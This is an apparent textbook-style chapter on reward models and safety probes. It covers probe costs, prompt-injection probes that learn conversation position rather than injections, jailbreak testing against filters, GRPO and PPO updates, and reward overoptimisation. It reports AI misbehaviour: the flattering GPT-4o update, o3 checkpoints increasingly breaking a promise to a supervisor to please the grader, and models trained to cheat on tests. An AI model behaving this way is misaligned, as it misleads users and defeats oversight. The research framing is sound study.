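A probe needs little extra computation because the policy has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, which is 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues likewise estimate that their probes need less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier.

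Serving a probe still takes some engineering. Alfano and colleagues withheld each token from the user until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the policy's four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%, but throughput per GPU fell by about 20%.

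A filter that uses a probe also works with only one policy. The probe needs access to that model's activations and has to be retrained when a new model replaces it, whereas a text classifier can filter the answers of any model.

### Probes that learn the surrounding conversation

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Companies use probes to screen this material and send anything suspicious to a slower check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that such a probe can score very well without learning much about injections.

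The probes are usually trained on simulated tasks in which an attack occurs. The moment just after the agent reads the injection counts as positive, and the other moments in the same run count as negative. But injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers describing only position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00.

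To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers built two kinds of harmless example for comparison. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They then added such examples to the training data as matched negatives, along with other moments from attack-free runs and some attacks without that formatting. The table gives medians for six models.

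| | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Successful attacks caught, with a stricter threshold | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

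The first three rows use a threshold of 50%, and the last uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal material in the training applications. In familiar applications, most of the improvement in the last row came from a different way of fitting the probe, which reached 91% on the usual data. The reduction in false alarms came mainly from the new examples. In a separate comparison, clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Look-alikes did most to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, so a developer needs both clean twins and look-alikes.

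If 1% of items contain an attack, the usual probe at the 50% threshold would send about 315,000 of every million items in familiar applications to the second check, compared with 74,000 after matched training. At one second per item, the second check would take about 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 hours after matched training.

Most clean twins score below a strict threshold, so much of the problem is hidden at that setting. When thresholds were set on each new application's own normal traffic, the usual probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the matched probe caught 74%. Matched training therefore doesn't always catch more attacks. It mainly makes the filter less likely to flag harmless material that resembles an attack, and the amount of such material depends on the application. A simple text classifier, which doesn't use activations, had the same fault. It flagged 81% of look-alikes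 in familiar applications when trained on the usual data and 4% when trained on the matched data.

### Users can adapt to a filter

A filter does not change the policy's weights, so the policy does not learn to give answers that the filter misses, as it might if the same monitor were used to penalize it during training. But users can see which requests fail and change what they ask, so the requests that reach a deployed filter may become harder than those in its test set.

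Recorded attacks cannot reproduce how an attacker adapts to feedback from the probe. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no such feedback. Even so, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours they tested. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

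Anthropic's tests are more informative here because people attacked the working system and could learn from its refusals. After an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody had found one method that got the version with the probe to answer all eight questions in detail. Paid testers had not found such a method for the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

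## Training a model on the scores

Each training step uses the scores to make a small change to the policy's weights, and training repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. Each change alters the answers that the reward model scores next.

### One update

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. One update has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt from the current policy.
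2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a policy can give only four answers to the question about the South African president, each with probability 25%, and its only weights are four logits, one per answer. The group contains each answer once, and the mean score is 0.5. Each logit changes by 0.1 times its answer's advantage.

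| Answer | Score | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source | 2.0 | +1.5 | +0.15 | 28.8% |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.05 | 26.1% |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 24.8% |
| Jacob Zuma | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 20.3% |

The third answer's probability falls slightly even though its logit stays the same, because the probabilities must sum to one. If all four answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the scores would not change the model.

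In a real language model, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. GRPO applies the answer's advantage to every token, including those in any bad sentences of a good answer. All answers share the model's billions of weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the policy's answers to other prompts. This is how training generalises, and also how the scorer's mistakes spread to other prompts.

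The update follows from a formula called the policy gradient, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives for whole answers:

gradient of the expected score = average of r(y) × ∇ ln π(y), over answers y drawn from π

Here ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The formula holds because the expected score is the sum of π(y) × r(y), and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) × ∇ ln π(y). Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes estimates from small samples less noisy. (The group mean isn't quite a constant, since it includes the answer's own score. With G answers, this shrinks the average gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/G without changing its direction.)

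The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, that would turn the advantages into 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The division gives every prompt similar influence, including prompts where the scores differ only because of noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this division.

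Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm behind the first RLHF systems, uses a value function's prediction at each token instead of the group mean, so different tokens in an answer can have different advantages. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, since the policy wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. GRPO keeps this limit but needs no value function. Liu and colleagues cite the value function as one reason PPO takes so much computation.

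Either algorithm can include the KL penalty from the shared objective. A common method subtracts τ × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] from each answer's score. If τ = 0.1 and an answer is twice as likely under the policy being trained as under the reference policy, its score drops by about 0.07.

### Three routes from a score to the weights

PPO and GRPO use each score only as a number, so they work equally well whether it comes from a neural network, a set of software tests or a person typing in ratings.

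A simpler method is to sample several answers, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a special case of the policy gradient, in which the answers come from a fixed dataset and every advantage is 1. If the developer in the example kept only the top answer, the policy would learn to give that answer more often, but it would learn nothing from "Jacob Zuma" scoring much worse than "I don't know".

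The third method treats the scorer as part of the network being trained. It computes how the score would change with each small change to the answer, and passes this gradient back into the policy. This is easiest with images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) lists several such methods for image generators, including one that passes the gradient back through every step of generation and others that pass it through only some steps to save computation. Text is harder because a token is a discrete choice. In speech synthesis, *RRPO* (2025) builds on a method that replaces this choice with a differentiable approximation called Gumbel-Softmax.

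| Route | What the policy learns from | Suitable scorers | When a scorer's error can affect the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating selected answers | The text of the top-scoring samples | Any | When a sample contains it |
| Policy gradient (PPO, GRPO) | The advantage of each sample | Any | When a sample contains it |
| Differentiating through the scorer | The gradient of the score with respect to the answer | Differentiable ones | Even when no sample contains it |

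A faint pattern of pixels might raise an image's score without improving the image. The reward model's gradient can point towards that pattern from the first update, whereas a policy gradient can reinforce it only after the generator has produced something like it by chance. *ReDiF* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives this as a reason to prefer the policy gradient, which follows the reward model's gradient only on average and with some smoothing, but adds that policy gradients can also exploit flaws in the reward model. *RRPO* likewise warns that an exact gradient amplifies any such flaw, and it makes the reward model more robust before using its gradient.

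### What training gains

A trained policy runs without the scorer and needs only one answer per request, so training can soon save more computation than it used. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 updates, sampling 512 answers each time, or 102,400 in all. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so it would generate as many extra answers after about 6,800 requests. This comparison leaves out the computation for the weight updates, but a popular service answers millions of requests.

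Training can also reach answers that sampling would rarely find. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 almost always fails. If each update multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 1.1, the policy solves the problem more than half the time after 73 updates. The policy must still produce some correct solutions for the updates to reinforce, though practice on easier problems that need the same method can also raise the odds.

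### Why repeated updates demand more of the scorer

The same compounding applies to answers that the scorer overrates. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. If each round trained the current policy to imitate its own best-of-16 answers perfectly, two rounds would match best-of-256 from the original policy, and five would match best-of-1,048,576.

Suppose the reference policy gives a particular flawed answer once in a million attempts, and the scorer rates it 2 points above all other answers, which have equal scores. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the flawed answer's probability relative to the others by e^(2/τ), where τ is the KL weight, so the result depends heavily on τ.

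| Use of the scorer | Probability of the flawed answer |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1 in a million |
| Best-of-16 | About 16 in a million |
| Optimum of the objective with τ = 0.2 | About 2% |
| Optimum of the objective with τ = 0.1 | 99.8% |

The jump between the last two rows comes from the penalty for moving so far from the starting model. Always giving the flawed answer puts the policy at a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The penalty for this is 2.76 points at τ = 0.2, which is more than the 2 points the policy gains, but only 1.38 points at τ = 0.1.

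Unlimited training would end at these optima, but real training may never reach them. A policy gradient cannot reinforce the flawed answer until the policy has produced it. If the policy's probability of giving that answer stayed at one in a million, 100,000 independent samples would have about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Baldo and colleagues sampled about that many answers in their entire run, spread over thousands of prompts.

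However, training can also reach a rare answer gradually. Suppose the flawed answer contains six flattering phrases, and the policy includes each one independently with probability 10%. All six appear together in one answer in a million. If each phrase adds a third of a point to the score, training can reinforce the phrases separately, because 47% of answers already contain at least one. Once training has raised each probability to 50%, all six appear together in one answer in 64.

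Baldo and colleagues observed drift of this kind. When they trained a policy to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A second policy, trained on a reward model for short stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. An annotator comparing two answers would have little reason to object to either habit, because neither is a mistake in a single answer. Such habits also spread to text that the reward model did not score. In the story-writing run, the share of reasoning traces naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

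A scorer for training therefore has to be accurate on answers that become common only because of its own scores.

*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people want. In a 2022 experiment the chapter describes, researchers at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and used the other only for checking. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.

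### How much optimisation a reward model can take

The classic measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n.

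In both cases, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the reference policy's average reward set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Training: true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both depend on the method and the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n does best at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or roughly n = 1,400. At d = 5, or 25 nats, its answers are no better than the reference policy's. The formula for training peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The best-of-n formula was tested more strictly, since Gao and colleagues chose its form using results up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

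Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before quality declined. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

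Gao and colleagues connect the coefficient α to independent noise in the proxy's scores, which makes part of every gain illusory. They attribute the decline, and most of the coefficient β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

#### Training and best-of-n at the same score

At the same KL divergence, training changed the true reward less than best-of-n did, both while quality was rising and while it was falling. This doesn't show that training is safer, because some of the divergence in training has nothing to do with the reward. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In training, each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how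 strongly different methods optimise.

At equal proxy reward, however, training and best-of-n overoptimised similarly. Training initially delivered less true reward than best-of-n but later peaked at a higher level. The evidence therefore shows that training can raise the reward model's score further, which first increases true reward and later leads to overoptimisation, but it does not show that training exploits the reward model more for each point of score gained.

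Best-of-n normally runs out of compute long before that, because a divergence of 50 nats would take about 10²² samples per prompt. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a small policy's divergence passed 200 nats in ordinary training runs.

#### The effect of a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments. When they added one, the true reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping earlier would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, with no measurable gain in true reward. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues' evidence is more direct, but they caution that their result may depend on the training settings.

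The result makes sense when the penalty is very small, like the weight of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used. The optimal policy is then close to always giving the single highest-scoring answer, so the main limit on how far the policy moves is the number of updates. A larger penalty limits the distance even if training continues indefinitely, as the one-in-a-million example shows, but someone still has to choose the right distance.

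### What later work confirmed and revised

Quality also rises and then falls during training in much newer models. Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in 2026, and measured quality with separate benchmarks instead of a gold reward model. The policy fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative writing benchmark. The reward models' scores kept rising throughout. A language model graded the MindEval conversations, so this measure is imperfect too, but scores from a second language model, made by another developer, also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54. Training on conversations of up to four replies, instead of single replies, produced the same pattern.

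Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites 2024 research that found the same shape in direct preference optimization and similar methods.

Aouad and colleagues also fill a gap that Gao and colleagues left. The earlier study found that more preference data helped, but no simple formula for how much. In the newer study's theoretical model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. No method can then gain more than

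σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For σ = 1 and the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92. Choosing the best of 16 such answers with perfect knowledge gains 1.77, so the limit is fairly tight.

According to the formula, a developer should allow more divergence as the preference data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M. Returns to more data diminish sharply, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

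To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest true reward from best-of-n, at any n up to 8,192, was close to linear in √(ln M). A line in ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy and trained no policies, so they did not retest the comparison between training and best-of-n.

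### Refreshing the scorer

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved to unfamiliar answers, a natural remedy is to label some of those answers and retrain it. Developers call this iterated or online RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the latest policy.
2. Ask annotators which answer in each pair is better.
3. Train a new reward model, usually on the new comparisons together with the old ones.
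4. Train the policy on the new reward model, starting either from the reference policy or from the latest one.

Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve for training that splitting a total distance d into k equal parts, with a new reward model for each, should add β × d × ln k to the true reward. For β = 0.1, d = 10 and four rounds, the gain is 1.39. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. New reward models don't fix the part of the problem that α describes, because independent noise affects familiar answers as well.

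Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. Refreshing the reward model helped a great deal. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies fell below the reference point of 0, while those of fourth-round policies stayed above it. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or averaging old and new reward models. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

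Restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score did not exceed 0 in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, which limited how much later updates could improve it.

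Baldo and colleagues tried a more targeted refresh of the reward model. They listed the habits that the counselling policy had picked up, built about 15,000 comparisons in which an answer without these habits beat one with them, and retrained the reward model on these plus the original 30,000. The new policy still overoptimised, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy did not predict either failure. Penalising new habits as they appeared during training worked better. With the original reward model, the final MindEval score was 3.80 with this penalty and 3.37 without it.

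Developers can also update the reward model continuously. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, keeps refitting it on real videos and the generator's latest output. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a scorer that adapt to each other can settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. It concludes that the scorer still needs preference data from people.

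### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert quotes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model encouraged them.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often informative but can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

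For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training favors it instead, even though neither signal has changed.

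OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial was likely to miss a fault that those same ratings had contributed to. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

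The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights. Removing the new reward signal would not have helped by itself, since its effects were already in the model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish experiments that isolate the effect of each change.

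### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy trained on scores for long enough may go beyond specific high-scoring habits and learn to work out what the grader (whatever assigns the score) rewards. It may then do that even when users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

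The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then follows its grader's preference, the model is sensitive to what it has learned about the grader. The documents need to describe both preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same.

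The test used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
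|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents.

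Using a grader only at inference cannot have this effect, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, where the trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Such runs often use automatic tests as graders, so the result applies more to training on scores in general than to preference reward models. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why later checkpoints reacted more strongly to the same documents.

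Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests provide a further check. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had independently noticed that the training seemed to have affected Kimi K2.5 less deeply.

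## Testing a scorer for the use it will have

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of labeled comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will do at picking among finished answers. It predicts the results of training much less well, since those also depend on how far apart the scores are and which policy writes the answers.

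### One benchmark and two uses

RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1%.

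To test whether these scores predict success at selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its picks. This figure is for a fairly weak policy; the researchers dropped stronger ones because more of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked.

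They then trained the same policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models, seven of which are shown in the table. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
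| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

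Very bad scorers gave bad results in both PPO training and best-of-16 sampling. But nine reward models from the Tulu lineage, all trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 and still produced policies within 1.2 points of each other. Their best-of-16 results differed by 5.8 points.

The reward model in the last row was the best selector of all 17, yet training on its scores improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Training on the other two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved it by 1.7 and 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the Tulu group. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so a shared base is not enough for the larger gains. Across the 14 reward models with ordinary preference data, the best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at about −0.5, mainly because of the three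 Llama-based ones.

Reward models also perform worse when prompts are unfamiliar. The two trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. They were also worse at selecting responses than their benchmark scores would suggest, so the mismatch affects selection as well as training.

The PPO figures are somewhat flattering because each comes from the best checkpoint across runs with several settings. A reward model that first improves the policy and later ruins it is scored only on the peak. This may partly explain why the decent scorers look so alike. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage instead of using the published weights. They don't establish why lineage matters, and the 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based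 LLM Reasoning* still describes the link between accuracy and training results as poorly understood.

### Why training depends on the gaps between scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy is not enough. They define a quantity called reward variance for a given prompt and policy:

reward variance = average of (r(y) − r̄)², over answers y drawn from the policy

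Here r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a scorer can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance.

Suppose a policy gives each of four answers to the question about the South African president with probability 25%. One scorer ranks all four correctly, but with tiny gaps between their scores. Another leaves wide gaps but swaps the top two answers.

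| Answer | True quality | Scorer with tiny gaps | Scorer with wide gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Jacob Zuma | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The policy's average true quality starts at 0.55. One training update again changes each answer's logit by 0.1 times its advantage.

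| | Tiny gaps | Wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.1 |
| True quality with best-of-4 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| True quality after one training update | 0.5504 | 0.561 |
| True quality at the optimum with a KL weight of τ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the scorer with the perfect order does better. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In training, the scorer with the error improves the policy about 26 times as much in the first update. With no KL penalty and unlimited updates, the scorer with the perfect order would do better, because training would end at the best answer (quality 1.0) instead of the second best (0.8). With a penalty of τ = 0.1, its score gaps are too small to outweigh the penalty for moving far from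 the reference policy, so even unlimited training reaches a quality of only 0.59.

The start is slow because the advantages, and with them the policy gradient, are close to zero when nearly everything the policy writes gets the same score. The gradient could in principle grow quickly once training began, but Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

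(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

Experiments on Pythia-2.8B tested the theory, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth proxy was the true reward with the gaps between scores shrunk and their order preserved.

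| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

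The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken gaps between its scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. Later, training on the true reward did better, because gains from an imperfect proxy level off sooner and can turn into losses.

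After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which had its rewards deliberately flattened, so the negative one does not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

#### Why the best scorer depends on the policy

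Reward variance depends on both the scorer and the policy. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. If the policy writes that answer with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a policy that writes it 10% of the time and about 0.0001 for one that writes it once in 10,000 attempts. Training on this scorer can improve the first policy quickly but the second hardly at all. With a scorer that rewards a different excellent answer, the reverse might be true.

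Razin and colleagues found such differences with four public reward models and a range of Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed from policy to policy. High variance was not enough to raise the true reward, since RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

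This may help explain the lineage effect in RewardBench 2, since a reward model from another lineage might separate the policy's typical answers less well. Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance in those runs, so this explanation is a guess.

### What normalising the scores changes

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, seems to remove the problem. In the example, the scorer with tiny gaps then produces advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. One update raises the average true quality to 0.588, slightly more than the 0.584 from the scorer with wide gaps.

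But the division magnifies errors as much as real differences. If every score also contains an arbitrary error with a standard deviation of 0.02, real differences make up 99.6% of the variance for the scorer with wide gaps, but only 24% for the scorer with tiny gaps. After normalisation, both scorers push the policy equally hard, but most of the second scorer's push is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

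The experimental results differ with the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a Bradley–Terry style reward model. Leaving out the division raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong scores on mathematics. Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) also tested mathematics in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They found that the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, where it works like a step size adapted to each prompt. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

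Leaving out the division can also cause trouble when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small policy to call software tools, using separate rewards for correctness and format. The policy used the correct format 76% of the time when trained with the division and never when trained without it.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that rescaling doesn't help when every answer in a group has the same score. Multiplying all of a scorer's outputs by a constant doesn't fix small gaps between scores either. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. Normalisation therefore weakens their argument most for exact rewards, such as software tests. For a learned reward model, the gaps still have to be large compared with the model's errors.

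### Where the two uses agree

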